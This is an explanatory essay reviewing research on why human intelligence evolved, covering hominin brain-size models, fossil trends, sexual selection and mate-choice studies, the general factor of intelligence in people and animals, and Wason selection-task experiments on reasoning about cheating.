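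*A Theory of Human Life History Evolution* (Kaplan and colleagues, 2000) compared how much food people of different ages produce and eat in foraging groups such as the Ache of Paraguay and the Hiwi of Venezuela. Young people ate more than they produced until around 18 or 20, whereas chimpanzees largely feed themselves from about the age of five. Hunters kept improving into their thirties, well after reaching full strength. Adults produced a surplus that supported the young during the long period of learning.

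This is roughly what the model requires, because it suggests that learning to hunt keeps bringing benefits for many years. It is weaker evidence about causes. Hunting may have favored large brains because it is hard to learn, but people may also have taken up hard-to-learn kinds of hunting because they already had large brains.

Other primates provide a comparison that doesn't depend on the model. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality* (2017), DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 species. Fruit eaters had larger brains for their body size than leaf eaters did, while measures of social life, including group size, did not predict brain size once diet was taken into account. A plausible reason is that ripe fruit is scattered and seasonal, so finding it takes more memory and planning than finding leaves. But fruit is also richer in energy, and may simply have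 provided enough to sustain a large brain.

### A large brain as a by-product of fertility

The 2018 model showed the end point of brain evolution but not the steps leading to it. González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, added those steps. The starting population had brains and bodies about as large as those of australopithecines, small-brained relatives of humans that walked upright. When González-Forero switched to the mixture of challenges that best fits modern humans, the average adult brain evolved from about 0.6 to about 1.3 kilograms.

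Following the process step by step made it possible to see what selection was acting on. In the model, every female has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next, and her fertility depends only on how many mature ovarian follicles she has. (These are the structures that release eggs.) Selection therefore acts directly on follicles and on nothing else. Brain size changes only because it is genetically linked to follicle count, according to this rule:

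*change in brain size = mutation supply × the sum, over all ages, of (covariance between brain size and follicle count at that age × fitness gained from extra follicles at that age)*

In the model, brain size doesn't evolve if its covariance with follicle count is zero at every age. This covariance arises as the body develops. A mutation that directs more energy to a girl's brain can make her more skilled, which gives her more energy as an adult, and some of that energy goes into follicles. Such mutations spread because they also increase fertility later in life. Difficult foraging and long-lasting benefits from learning strengthen the link between brains and follicles, but they don't create direct selection for brain size.

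*Why did the human brain size evolve?* (González-Forero and Gómez-Robles, 2025) concludes that, in its model, human brain size is a spandrel, a by-product of selection for fertility. The extra brain tissue is still useful in the model, where it stores the skills that females use to get food. The conclusion depends on separating direct selection on a trait from total selection, which includes the trait's effects through other traits. Total selection mostly favors larger brains early in the expansion but slightly disfavors them by the end.

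How surprising this is depends on what counts as an adaptation. A brain that raised fertility by supplying the energy for more follicles seems to qualify, at least during the early growth. A finch's beak would also be a by-product in a model like this, because a better beak leads to more eggs only by bringing in more food. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles reply that even total selection doesn't make the final brain size strictly an adaptation, since a slightly smaller brain would have been better. Their stronger point is that an unusually large organ that uses a lot of energy can evolve without direct selection on its size. When other researchers suggested this about the human brain, most commentators dismissed it as intuitively unlikely.

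The model's outcome also depends on the starting point. If the ancestors develop small bodies, the conditions that otherwise produce a human-sized brain can make the brain disappear. González-Forero says the work illustrates why the human brain could have evolved to its present size but does not establish why it did.

### What the fossils add

Fossils provide an independent test of the model, because González-Forero and Gardner fitted it to adult sizes and not to how those sizes evolved. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles compared the model with fossils of six human species. They assumed that each evolutionary step takes 11,500 years, the time a new mutation might need to spread through the population. The predicted path to modern humans has about 250 steps, which would take 2.8 million years at that rate, close to the age of the genus *Homo*.

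The other paths fit less well. In the model, *Homo heidelbergensis*, a species that preceded modern humans, reaches its typical brain size within about 1.1 million years. This is much too early, since fossils show brains of that size only from about 600,000 years ago. Neanderthal brains also grow too soon. The predicted brain of the early species *Homo habilis* swings between 400 grams and almost a kilogram before it settles, which is even less realistic. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles think the model's abrupt changes in conditions may be part of the cause, since real environments probably changed more gradually.

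The model fits the evidence on culture better. It requires the benefits of learning to start lasting longer after *Homo erectus* and before *Homo heidelbergensis*, and stone tools suggest that cumulative culture began around then. This match supports the model only indirectly, because the model represents culture only through the shape of a learning curve.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, used fossils to test whether brains grew mainly when a new species appeared or gradually while each species existed. They did not assume any particular cause for the growth. They collected 285 measurements of the space inside fossil skulls up to seven million years old. Many of the skulls have uncertain dates or could belong to more than one species, and 184 had no body-size estimate of their own. To allow for this,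 the researchers repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data, each with different plausible values and a different family tree.

One study found that brains grew relative to body size within species. After accounting for body size and ancestry, it found no separate trend from earlier species to later ones. Growth was faster in more recent species, with a correlation of 0.74 between recency and growth rate. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* had already reported an accelerating trend across species.

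This pattern is evidence against both a single constant pressure toward larger brains and the view that brains grew in short bursts separated by long periods without change. It is also a problem for the existing version of González-Forero's model, in which the brains of *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals grow quickly at first and then level off. In the fossils, the brains of later species were still growing, and faster than those of earlier ones.

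Püschel and colleagues suggest that positive feedback could cause acceleration. Larger brains might have made culture, technology, language or social life more complex, which would then have made larger brains more useful. The fossil trend can't show which of these was involved. It would also fit another feedback they don't discuss, in which people choose clever mates and their children inherit both the cleverness and the preference for it.

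### Intelligence as a peacock's tail

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller developed that idea in his book *The Mating Mind* (2000). His *Precis of 'The mating mind'* starts from abilities that seem to do little for survival, such as art, music, humor and the more elaborate uses of language. Miller estimates that the average person knows 60,000 words, while 850 are enough for everyday communication in an artificial language called Basic English. People can warn, trade and make threats in Basic English, and have written astronomy textbooks in it. Miller suggests that most of the other words serve to impress.

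Miller first thought a runaway process might explain this. If females in some ancestral population happened to prefer clever males, their offspring would tend to inherit both the preference and the cleverness, and each would reinforce the other. He gave up this version because it predicts large sex differences in intelligence, and the measured differences are very small. In his later version, both sexes are choosy about mates and display their mental abilities.

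In that version, intelligence is a *fitness indicator*, a trait that reveals how healthy an animal is and how few harmful mutations it carries. The peacock's tail is the standard example. A sick or starving peacock can't grow a large tail, so a peahen who chooses a male with a large tail tends to get a healthy mate with good genes. If weak peacocks could grow large tails as easily as healthy ones, tail size would reveal nothing about health or genes, and peahens would lose their preference for large tails.

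Miller argues that the brain is well suited to this role. Its growth depends on about half of all human genes, so mutations almost anywhere may affect it. It also uses over 25 percent of an adult's energy, despite making up only 2 percent of body weight, so it is sensitive to poor health and nutrition. He also distinguishes handicaps, which are reliable because they burden the animal, from indexes, which are reliable because they are directly connected with the animal's condition. He thinks intelligence is probably an index, while art, music and humor are more like handicaps, such as the peacock's tail.

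Miller's theory is partly compatible with the foraging theories. He accepts that ordinary natural selection explains most of the mind, including the abilities people use to forage, raise children and avoid predators. He wants to explain why an efficient ape-sized brain evolved into a large one that needs a lot of energy and produces things like flirtatious conversation. He also thinks his theory is easier to test than most accounts of mental evolution, because people today should still have their ancestors' preferences. If so, they should be able to recognize intelligence in a possible partner and find it attractive.

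### Do people find intelligence attractive?

In surveys, people rank intelligence among the most desirable traits in an ideal partner. But these stated preferences don't match very well whom they are attracted to in person. An earlier study found some evidence that measured intelligence is attractive, but it involved only 15 men.

Driebe, Sidari and colleagues ran two larger studies for *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive* (2021). In the first, they gave 88 men in Germany eight intelligence tests and combined the results into one general score. They then photographed the men and filmed them reading vowels aloud, reading difficult newspaper headlines, miming a word, and trying to make the experimenter laugh within 30 seconds. Then 179 women rated the men, with separate groups judging intelligence, funniness, physical attractiveness and appeal as a partner.

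Some of the women rated each man's appeal several times, first from photographs and then as they saw more of him. If intelligence is attractive, the ratings of the more intelligent men should have risen more than those of the others once the women heard them read the headlines or tell a joke.

The women could detect intelligence to some extent. Their average ratings of the men's intelligence correlated with the men's test scores at 0.34, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But more intelligent men were slightly less appealing (a coefficient of −0.07, compared with 1.15 for physical attractiveness), and the headlines and the joke did not raise their appeal any more than other men's. Funny men were more appealing, but the women did not find the more intelligent men any funnier, which counts against the idea that humor is a display of intelligence.

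In the second study, 763 first-year psychology students at an Australian university took a 20-question vocabulary test, went on three-minute speed dates and rated one another. The correlation between their test scores and the average ratings of intelligence they received was only 0.12. Test scores had essentially no relationship with appeal as a partner (a coefficient of −0.01, with a confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.04). Being perceived as intelligent was associated with greater appeal (0.30), as was being perceived as funny (0.41). The researchers found no evidence that these results differed between men and women.

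People are thus attracted to those they believe to be intelligent, but they are mostly responding to something other than intelligence. This may be a halo effect, in which good-looking people also seem cleverer, or people may be responding to misleading signs. For example, Driebe and colleagues cite research in which fluent speakers seemed more intelligent but did not score higher on tests. This is a problem for Miller's theory because a preference that evolved to find good genes should respond to accurate signs, and the ratings show that people can detect at least some of them.

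Studies of whether intelligent people have more sexual partners give mixed results. One found a correlation of 0.23 between verbal intelligence and a measure of the number of partners in women, but only 0.05 in men. Among men in a large British genetic database, genes associated with higher intelligence were also associated with fewer sexual partners (genetic correlation −0.18). Counting partners is a crude test, however, because choosy people may have fewer.

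One reply to the speed-dating result, drawn from Miller's account, is that choosing a long-term partner takes much longer than three minutes. He imagines an ancestral couple who talk for two hours a day at three words a second, for the three months or so that it takes to conceive a child. That comes to about two million words, or one million each. At the same rate, a couple on a three-minute date exchange about 540 words, or about 0.03 percent of that total. A partner's intelligence might therefore be obvious after a month even if it was barely noticeable on the first date.

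The reply is reasonable, and the German study doesn't rule it out. Driebe and colleagues asked the women to rate the men as both short-term and long-term partners, but the two sets of ratings were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.92. This suggests that the women couldn't judge much about a long-term relationship from a few short videos. The speed daters were also all university students, who probably differ less in vocabulary than people in general, which would make any effect harder to detect.

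But the reply also leaves the theory with less support. If intelligence matters only after long acquaintance, the evidence has to come from lasting relationships. Miller points out that couples resemble each other more in vocabulary than in almost any other mental trait, as they should if both partners are choosing a clever mate. But the same would happen if people mostly met their partners at school or work, among others with a similar education. Even a clear preference for clever partners might exist because competent partners provide better for a family, rather than because they have good genes.

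In *Problem-solving males become more attractive to female budgerigars*, Chen and colleagues (2019) found an effect closer to this last possibility in a small parrot species. They first let each female choose between two males. They then trained the male she had rejected to open puzzle boxes containing food, and let her watch him succeed while her favorite failed. Afterward, females spent more time near the trained males. Females in a comparison group, who had not seen the rejected male solve a puzzle, did not change their preference.

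The experiment shows that seeing a male solve problems can make him more attractive to females. The human studies did not test this, because nobody in them solved a useful problem. The successful males owed their skill to training, so the experiment doesn't show that females were choosing good genes. The females may have preferred a male who could get at food. If human ancestors had a similar preference, foraging and mate choice would have favored the same abilities, and their effects would be hard to separate.

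### The argument from rarity

In *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not “Intelligent”*, the biologist Anna Dornhaus makes a more recent case for sexual selection that doesn't rely on measured preferences. Dornhaus observes that many cognitive skills have evolved repeatedly. Insects, for instance, can learn from one another, recognize individuals and form general concepts. Biologists can often explain a species' particular skills by how it lives. But human intelligence has evolved only once, although it seems useful enough that many species should have it. Dornhaus thinks natural selection for individual reproduction seems insufficient to explain this, and that sexual selection may be the most plausible alternative. Sexual selection often produces an extravagant trait, such as the peacock's tail, in one species but not in its relatives, and on this view human intelligence is a similarly rare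 accident.

The mate-choice argument explains why human intelligence is rare, but so would any theory that requires several unlikely conditions at once. In González-Forero's model, a human-sized brain evolves only with the right combination of difficult foraging, long-lasting benefits from learning and large-bodied ancestors, which is enough to make such brains rare without mate choice. The evidence for foraging is stronger at present because it includes diet in other primates and the long apprenticeship of hunters as well as the model. The evidence that mate choice enlarged the brain is mostly indirect, and the most direct tests have gone against it.

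### From what was selected to what is possible

Most of this research is about brain size, because fossils preserve it and models can predict it. But a larger brain doesn't necessarily handle a wider range of problems. Neanderthals had larger brains than modern humans, but researchers don't infer from this that they would have been better at mathematics. Miller reports that men's brains are about 100 cubic centimeters larger than women's, even after adjusting for body size, with no apparent difference in general intelligence. People invented writing and most of mathematics within the past 10,000 years, when, as González-Forero and Gómez-Robles note, human brains seem to have become somewhat smaller.

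In Miller's theory, sexual selection might favor people who invent attractive fantasies, as long as inventing them takes ability. He suggests that this helps to explain why most people prefer fiction to non-fiction. If people's ancestors instead needed intelligence to find food, their beliefs had to be accurate enough to keep them alive, which may seem to explain why their descendants are good at science.

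Both inferences concern what people find easy or enjoyable, but neither sets a limit on what they can learn. An ability to invent stories can also produce hypotheses, which other people can test. Dornhaus writes that evolution "does not promote open-ended increases in intelligence". Selection favors more intelligence only while it produces a net gain in offspring. This limits how large a brain will evolve, but it doesn't determine what a brain of a given size can do.

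Dornhaus describes how two kinds of bee forage. Cactus bees in the American Southwest specialize in a single species of cactus and inherit nearly everything they need to know about finding and handling its flowers. Bumble bees visit many kinds of flower and have to learn how to get into each one. They can also learn to find food in tunnels and mazes built by scientists, which their ancestors never encountered. Selection shaped both bees to collect nectar and pollen, but only the bumble bee acquired a way of learning that works on unfamiliar objects.

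## General intelligence as measured in people and other animals

Only a few tasks support the impression that a bumble bee that learns its way through a maze has a more general intelligence than a cactus bee. Psychologists study generality by giving the same individuals many different tests and checking whether those who do well on one also do well on the others. People tend to show this pattern, which psychologists call the *positive manifold*. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is also likely to be above average at arithmetic and at mentally rotating shapes, although these tests seem to have little in common. The *general factor*, or g, is a statistical account of the pattern in which a single quantity varies between people and affects their scores on every test to some degree.

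### How the general factor is found

Suppose that three tests correlate as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Pair of tests | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and arithmetic | 0.56 |
| Vocabulary and mental rotation | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic and mental rotation | 0.42 |

A test's *loading* is its correlation with g. If g is the only thing the tests share, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings. Multiplying the two correlations that involve vocabulary and dividing by the third therefore gives the square of vocabulary's loading, which is 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64. So vocabulary's loading is 0.8, and the same method gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for rotation. A squared loading is the share of the variation in a test's scores that g accounts for. The shares are 64, 49 and 36 percent, which average about 50 percent.

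One factor can fit almost any three positive correlations, so checking the idea requires a fourth test. If a memory test correlates at 0.40 with vocabulary, its loading must be 0.5, and it should correlate at 0.35 with arithmetic and 0.30 with rotation. If it doesn't, some of the tests share something besides g. Real tests often share more than g, so most models add narrower factors, such as one for spatial tests.

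Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, report that g usually explains around 40 percent of the variation in people's cognitive test scores. *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition* found 38.9 percent, using four tests taken by 76,783 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database. A person's g score also helps to predict school results, job performance and health.

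None of this shows that the brain has one general ability. In the commentary *Evolutionary psychology and intelligence research cannot be integrated the way Kanazawa (2010) suggested*, Penke, Borsboom and colleagues (2011) point to an alternative by the psychologist Godfrey Thomson, in which each test draws on a random sample of many separate mental processes. A mind might have 100 such processes, all independent and equally important, with the vocabulary test using 64 of them, the arithmetic test 49 and the rotation test 36. Vocabulary and arithmetic would then share about 31 processes, enough to produce a correlation of 0.56. The other two pairs would correlate at 0.48 and 0.42, the same as in the table, even though this mind has only a hundred narrow abilities.

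In another model that Penke and colleagues mention, abilities start out independent and help one another to develop, as a good memory might help a child learn words. The positive manifold therefore doesn't show whether the mind is a bundle of specialized programs, as Cosmides and Tooby propose, or has the domain-general mechanisms that Chiappe and MacDonald describe.

### Mice, monkeys and whole species

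Other animals seem to have something like g, which suggests that it does not come only from language or schooling. The best evidence comes from mice. In the usual set of tests, mice learn to tell smells apart, to avoid something unpleasant, and to find their way through a maze and across a pool of water. Burkart and colleagues report that one factor generally explains 30 to 40 percent of the variation in their performance. In a study of 43 mice, this factor was unrelated to direct measures of fear or to how well they could see, run and swim. In another study, it predicted how well mice could work out the meaning of a new item by ruling out the familiar ones.

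The evidence from primates is more limited. One factor explained 48 percent of the variation among 30 rhesus macaques on six tasks, and a study of 22 cotton-top tamarins also found a general factor. Studies this small can easily miss a factor that exists. Researchers needed data from thousands of people before they largely agreed about the structure of human intelligence.

Researchers can also compare species averages to see whether the species that does best at one thing does best at others. Burkart and colleagues call a general factor across species G, to distinguish it from g, which describes individuals. One analysis combined nine kinds of laboratory task across 24 groups of primates, and its G correctly predicted 85 percent of the species rankings. Another used published reports of tool use, innovation, deception, social learning and getting at hidden food in 62 species, and G explained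 65 percent of the variation. In both, G rose with brain size. The share a factor explains depends on how varied the sample is, so these figures don't mean that G is stronger than human g. A set of species running from lemurs to apes will produce a higher figure than twenty species of the same genus.

Studies that analyze individuals of several species together have mostly found no general factor. One covered 99 animals from seven primate species and 17 tasks. Burkart and colleagues suggest this is because individual scores are noisier than species averages, and because closely related species differ too little in G for it to be detected.

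A species-level factor could also arise without any general ability. Suppose one species has a single specialized skill, a second has that skill and another, and a third has both and one more. The third species would have the highest overall score, and scores on the tasks would correlate across species, although every skill is narrow. Burkart and colleagues think this explanation unlikely because it gives no reason for G to rise with brain size. But G would rise with brain size if each extra skill needed extra brain tissue.

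Several commentaries published with Burkart and colleagues' review object to the whole approach. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, argue that general intelligence is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", so a pattern of scores doesn't show what kind of mental process produced it or how that process evolved. The title of Arden and Zietsch's *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence* (2017) makes much the same point. Thomson's model shows that they are right that positive correlations alone don't establish general intelligence. Burkart and colleagues partly anticipate the objection by asking for outside checks, such as whether animals that score high on the general factor also reason well. Mice have passed some of these checks, but primates have hardly been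 tested on them.

Recent work has mostly shown how difficult it is to test animals fairly. According to the review *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals* (2025), great apes score almost perfectly on two common tests of self-restraint. On a third, which requires choosing the right door to reach food, they succeed only 24 percent of the time, and none of the three monkey species tested succeeded at all. When every animal passes or every animal fails a test, the scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on other tests.

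Researchers also disagree about what the tests measure. *Self-control has a social role in primates* (2025) reanalyzed five tests meant to measure inhibition in seven primate species and found two factors. Two tests seemed to involve self-control, while the other three, including the one with the doors, depended more on understanding physical causes. *Inhibitory Control, Shifting, and Working Memory Updating Domains form Cognitive Phenotypes* tested monkeys over at least 52 sessions and found low correlations and four factors, but it had only six monkeys.

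It is also unclear how much selection favors animals that do well on such tests. Madden, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?*, reviewed 45 studies of 26 species and found that more than 70 percent of the published relationships between cognition and survival or reproduction were not statistically significant. Results are mixed for bowerbirds, whose males build elaborate structures to attract females. One study of 21 birds found a weak general factor that was associated with mating success, while another of 11 birds found a stronger factor but no such association.

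### Toddlers, chimpanzees and orangutans

People obviously end up with far more abilities than other apes. They might have a general advantage in memory, learning and reasoning, or they might start with a few special skills that let them acquire the rest. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tried to find out by testing children before schooling could have much effect. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward as its container moved. Six were social, such as copying a demonstrated solution or following somebody's gaze. The average percentages of correct responses were:

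| Tasks | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 71 | 71 | 60 |
| Quantities | 67 | 68 | 63 |
| Causality | 65 | 66 | 55 |
| **All physical tasks** | **68** | **68** | **59** |
| Social learning | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Communication | 72 | 57 | 55 |
| Understanding others' minds | 65 | 40 | 36 |
| **All social tasks** | **74** | **36** | **33** |

A general advantage should have put the children ahead on both kinds of task. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others, and that children use these skills to acquire their group's knowledge. Such skills would give the cultural niche a psychological basis, since know-how can build up only if each generation is good at learning it.

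The tie between children and chimpanzees on physical tasks depends partly on a single trial in the causality score, in which the subject had to use a stick to reach a reward. Chimpanzees succeeded 74 percent of the time and children 23 percent. On the other three causality tasks, children averaged about 80 percent and chimpanzees about 63 percent. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the human specialty may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. They also note that humans designed and ran all the tests, although apes that were bolder with new people and objects did no better on the social tasks.

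Other researchers have since used versions of the same tests. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) cites similar results for bonobos in its introduction and found that ravens perform about as well as great apes. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* (2012) found the same for baboons and other monkeys. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that when a team on Tenerife tested 37 parrots, the birds often did no better than chance, even though the same species had done well in earlier experiments. Either these animals are more alike than their brain sizes suggest, or the tests are too crude to detect their differences. *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) gives some reason to suspect the tests, since researchers routinely check that human tests measure what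 they should and give stable results, but rarely do this for animal tests.

The battery has also produced conflicting results about g. Herrmann's team found no general factor in the correlations among individuals, either for the chimpanzees or for the children. Researchers later gave 13 of the tasks to 99 other chimpanzees and did find a general factor. The results held up when 86 of those chimpanzees were retested two years later. Because g is well established in people, the failure to find it in children suggests a problem with the tests or the analysis.

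### Is general intelligence an adaptation for novelty?

In *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation*, the psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa (2004) tries to fit g into the picture of the mind as a collection of specialized programs. He argues that ancestral life changed so little from one generation to the next that evolved programs could handle nearly everything. Occasionally, people faced a problem that no program covered, such as a brush fire started by lightning near the camp, a drought that wiped out all the usual foods, or a flash flood that cut someone off from the band. Those who could reason their way out survived more often, so selection produced a program for new problems, just as it produced others for detecting cheats and learning language. On his account, general intelligence was once a narrow specialty and now matters almost everywhere because almost everything in modern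 life is new.

Chiappe and MacDonald also think novelty favored general abilities, but they expect these to work together with the rest of the mind. Kanazawa holds that g is independent of the mind's other programs, so intelligent people should do better at evolutionarily new problems and no better at ancient ones. He tested this with American survey data that included a ten-word vocabulary quiz. After adjustment for age, quiz scores correlated at 0.53 with years of schooling and 0.19 with income, both of which are evolutionarily new. Scores were unrelated to whether people had ever married, and people with higher scores had slightly fewer children (−0.12).

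This is weak evidence. Schools teach vocabulary, so the correlation with schooling is partly built in. And as Kanazawa concedes, very intelligent people may not want to marry or have children, in which case the figures don't measure their ability to do so. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues (2011) tested the prediction more directly by giving 112 people 70 reasoning problems, and found that general intelligence predicted reasoning ability even when the content was evolutionarily familiar.

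Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, object that Kanazawa's theory isn't about g. A program for solving new problems would be a mechanism inside each person, like a heart. But g is a variable that describes how people differ, and nobody could have discovered it by studying one person. They compare g to birth weight, which may affect a person's later health, athletic ability and chances of survival. If nobody could weigh babies, a statistician might still infer birth weight from the correlations among these outcomes, but would be wrong to conclude that adults contain a birth-weight mechanism.

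If everyone had exactly the same mental abilities, test scores would not vary, so there would be no g. But people could solve just as many problems as before.

Kanazawa replied in 2010 that any adaptation can vary between people. Walking on two legs is universal among humans, for example, but people differ in how fast they run. Penke and colleagues answered that running speed also depends on the heart and on the motivation to train, so it doesn't measure a single adaptation. They added that people seem to use their brains differently to get the same intelligence score. They also doubted that natural selection can produce a program for dealing with novelty, because a fire and a flood have little in common except being unexpected.

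These replies remove Kanazawa's main evidence, which came from studies of g, but they don't show that people lack a general mechanism for reasoning. Borsboom and Dolan allow that differences in such a mechanism could cause differences in g, as differences between eyes cause differences in eyesight, but researchers would have to find the mechanism in some way other than studying g.

### Correlation and reach

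A general factor shows that abilities vary together, but not how far a species' abilities extend. One factor explains about 40 percent of the variation in test performance among people and 30 to 40 percent among mice. By that measure, their intelligence is about equally general, but mice can't learn algebra. The correlations would stay the same even if every person could solve twenty more problems on every test.

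The method also misses problems that nobody can solve. Such a problem, like the door task that no monkey solved, produces no differences between individuals and so contributes nothing to g. Designers of tests for humans leave out such items for the same reason. A strong general factor is therefore compatible both with a mind that has no fixed limit and with one whose limit is just beyond the hardest question on the test.

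Comparisons between species seem to offer more hope of extending a mind by enlarging it, because they suggest that larger brains improve performance on many tasks at once. But the trend covers only the range of primate brains, and it may level off beyond that range.

Scores at one age don't reliably predict what an individual can learn. At two and a half, the German children were no better than chimpanzees at judging quantities. Herrmann and colleagues regard this as the starting point humans share with other apes, before adults begin to teach children mathematics.

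## Experiments on ancestral and novel problems

A test score seldom shows why someone did well or badly, so some experimenters look for the reason by keeping a problem's logic the same and changing its subject. If people reason from logical form, the change should make little difference. If they rely on mental programs that evolved for problems their ancestors faced, such as catching cheats or finding food, they should do much better when the subject matches one of those problems. Other researchers study how people learn to do things their distant ancestors never did, such as read, do geometry or work with machinery.

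### Wason's four cards

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason introduced a puzzle about four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, K, 4 and 7. Participants must pick the cards they need to turn over to check the claim that every card with a vowel has an even number on the other side.

Only a vowel paired with an odd number would make the claim false. The A needs checking because it could have an odd number on its back, and the 7 needs checking because it could have a vowel. The K doesn't, because the claim isn't about consonants, and the 4 doesn't, because neither a vowel nor a consonant behind it would make the claim false. For any rule of the form "if P, then Q", the cards to turn over are P and not-Q.

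According to *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, only five of the first 128 students to try the task were right. Another 46 percent chose A and 4, and 33 percent chose only the A. Lampinen and colleagues (2024) note in *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* that very few people gave a fully correct answer even when Wason used examples and explanations to stop them from reading the rule backward.

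Most people succeed at a version about drinking. A police officer has to check that anyone drinking beer in a bar is over 19. The cards stand for four customers and show "beer", "Coke", "16 years" and "22 years". People readily see that the officer should check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink. The cards for these two customers are again P and not-Q.

### A rule about cheating

One explanation is that people have experience with bars but not with rules about vowels on cards. *The logic of social exchange* (Cosmides, 1989) proposed an evolutionary explanation instead. Trading favors benefits people only if they can spot partners who take a benefit without meeting its requirement. Selection should therefore have built a dedicated intelligence for exchange, a program that looks for people who took the benefit and people who did not meet the requirement. In the bar problem,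 their cards happen to be the logically correct ones.

To separate the two explanations, Cosmides used rules that no student had met before, such as that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. In one story, cassava root was a prized aphrodisiac that only tattooed men were entitled to eat. In another, men with and without tattoos lived in different places and perhaps just ate whatever was available. Only the first story made the rule a social contract, meaning a rule about earning a benefit.

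Each experiment had 24 Harvard students, who all solved four kinds of problem. In the first experiment the social contract was a tribal law, and in the second it was a private deal between two people. The percentages who chose P and not-Q were:

| Problem | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar social contract | 75 | 71 |
| Unfamiliar description | 21 | 25 |
| Abstract rule | 25 | 29 |
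| Familiar description, about travel | 46 | 38 |

Familiarity may have helped a little, but students did far better with an unfamiliar rule about a benefit than with a familiar rule about travel.

Cosmides then reversed the rule, so that any man with a tattoo eats cassava root. The logically correct choice was now to check the tattooed man and the man who wasn't eating cassava, whereas someone looking for cheats should check the man who was eating cassava and the man without a tattoo. In two further experiments, 67 and 75 percent of students chose the possible cheats. Only one student out of 48 gave the logical answer.

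The students clearly weren't following the form of the sentence, but they may not have been using a program for catching cheats either. They already knew from the story who was entitled to cassava root, so they may have taken the odd sentence as a clumsy statement of that law and then reasoned correctly about the law.

### The relevance objection

Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) argue in *Relevance theory explains the selection task* that most people interpret the rule as they would any other remark, rather than treating the puzzle as an exercise in logic. They work out what makes the rule worth saying, then pick the cards that bear on that. A claim about vowels and even numbers most easily suggests that some cards have both, so people check the A and the 4.

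People sometimes say "if P, then Q" mainly to deny that there is P without Q. For example, if Peter suggests buying cheap champagne and Mary answers, "If it is real champagne, it is expensive," she is denying that cheap champagne exists. Someone who understands a rule this way will look for P without Q, and so pick the correct cards.

If this is right, an experimenter can make the puzzle easy, even if it doesn't involve cheating, by making the exception easy to picture and giving people a reason to care whether any exist. In one experiment, 40 students imagined that they were journalists in a small country with a radical free-market economy, whose prince denied that it had any serious social problems. Half of them had to check his claim that everyone of working age has a job, and 70 percent chose the right cards. The other half had to check his claim that everyone over 65 is without a job,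 and only 25 percent succeeded. Both groups had the same background story and cards, but exceptions to the first claim have a common name, "unemployed", and the story gives the reader a reason to suspect that they exist.

The recipe also works with letters and numbers. A machine prints a 4 or a 6 on the front of each card and an A or an E on the back. It should print an E behind every 6, but it has sometimes printed an A. Mr. Bianchi repairs it and says it is working again, so if the front shows a 6, the back shows an E. 57 percent of students chose the right cards. In another version, the machine has never broken down and can print any number or letter, and Mr. Bianchi makes the same claim as a guess about what the machine is doing. Only 5 percent chose the right cards in that version. When the problem had just one of the recipe's two ingredients, 38 percent did.

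Cheating is therefore not necessary for success, although this doesn't rule out a cheater detector. In *Does the selection task detect cheater detection?*, Sperber and Girotto (2002) argue that Wason's task can't show whether people have one, because their understanding of the rule determines which cards they choose before a detector could affect the choice. They describe an experiment that used the rule that travelers to East Africa must have a cholera immunization. When the rule was in force and participants had to check whether a travel agency's clients had obeyed it, 62 percent chose P and not-Q. When the rule had lapsed and participants had to check whether misinformed clients had obeyed it anyway, only 15 percent did. Most now chose P and Q, the cards for people who might have followed the rule unnecessarily.

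Cosmides, Tooby and Laurence Fiddick had replied to the earlier paper that when two mental systems apply to the same problem, the more specialized one should take over. But Sperber and Girotto think that understanding what other people mean depends on an evolved, specialized mechanism too, so neither side believes that an all-purpose logical faculty produces the good scores.

### Later evidence on cheating

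Some psychologists proposed that people are good at checking any rule about what someone may or must do. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive specializations, social exchange, and the evolution of human intelligence*, tested this with a rule that anyone going out at night must tie a piece of red volcanic rock around one ankle. For this rule, 80 percent of participants chose the right cards, compared with 52 percent when the rule was about staying home and 44 percent when it was about taking out the garbage. All three rules set a condition on an action, but only the first controls access to something that most students want.

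In another experiment, participants had to check whether volunteers had broken a rule for assigning pupils to schools based on where the pupils lived. The logic of the problem was the same in every version, but the description of the volunteers changed. When the volunteers were mothers who might have cheated to get their own children into a better school, 68 percent of participants chose the right cards. The figure was 45 percent when the volunteers were angry about a friend's dismissal and might have broken the rule to cause trouble, and 27 percent when they were elderly and absent-minded and might have made mistakes.

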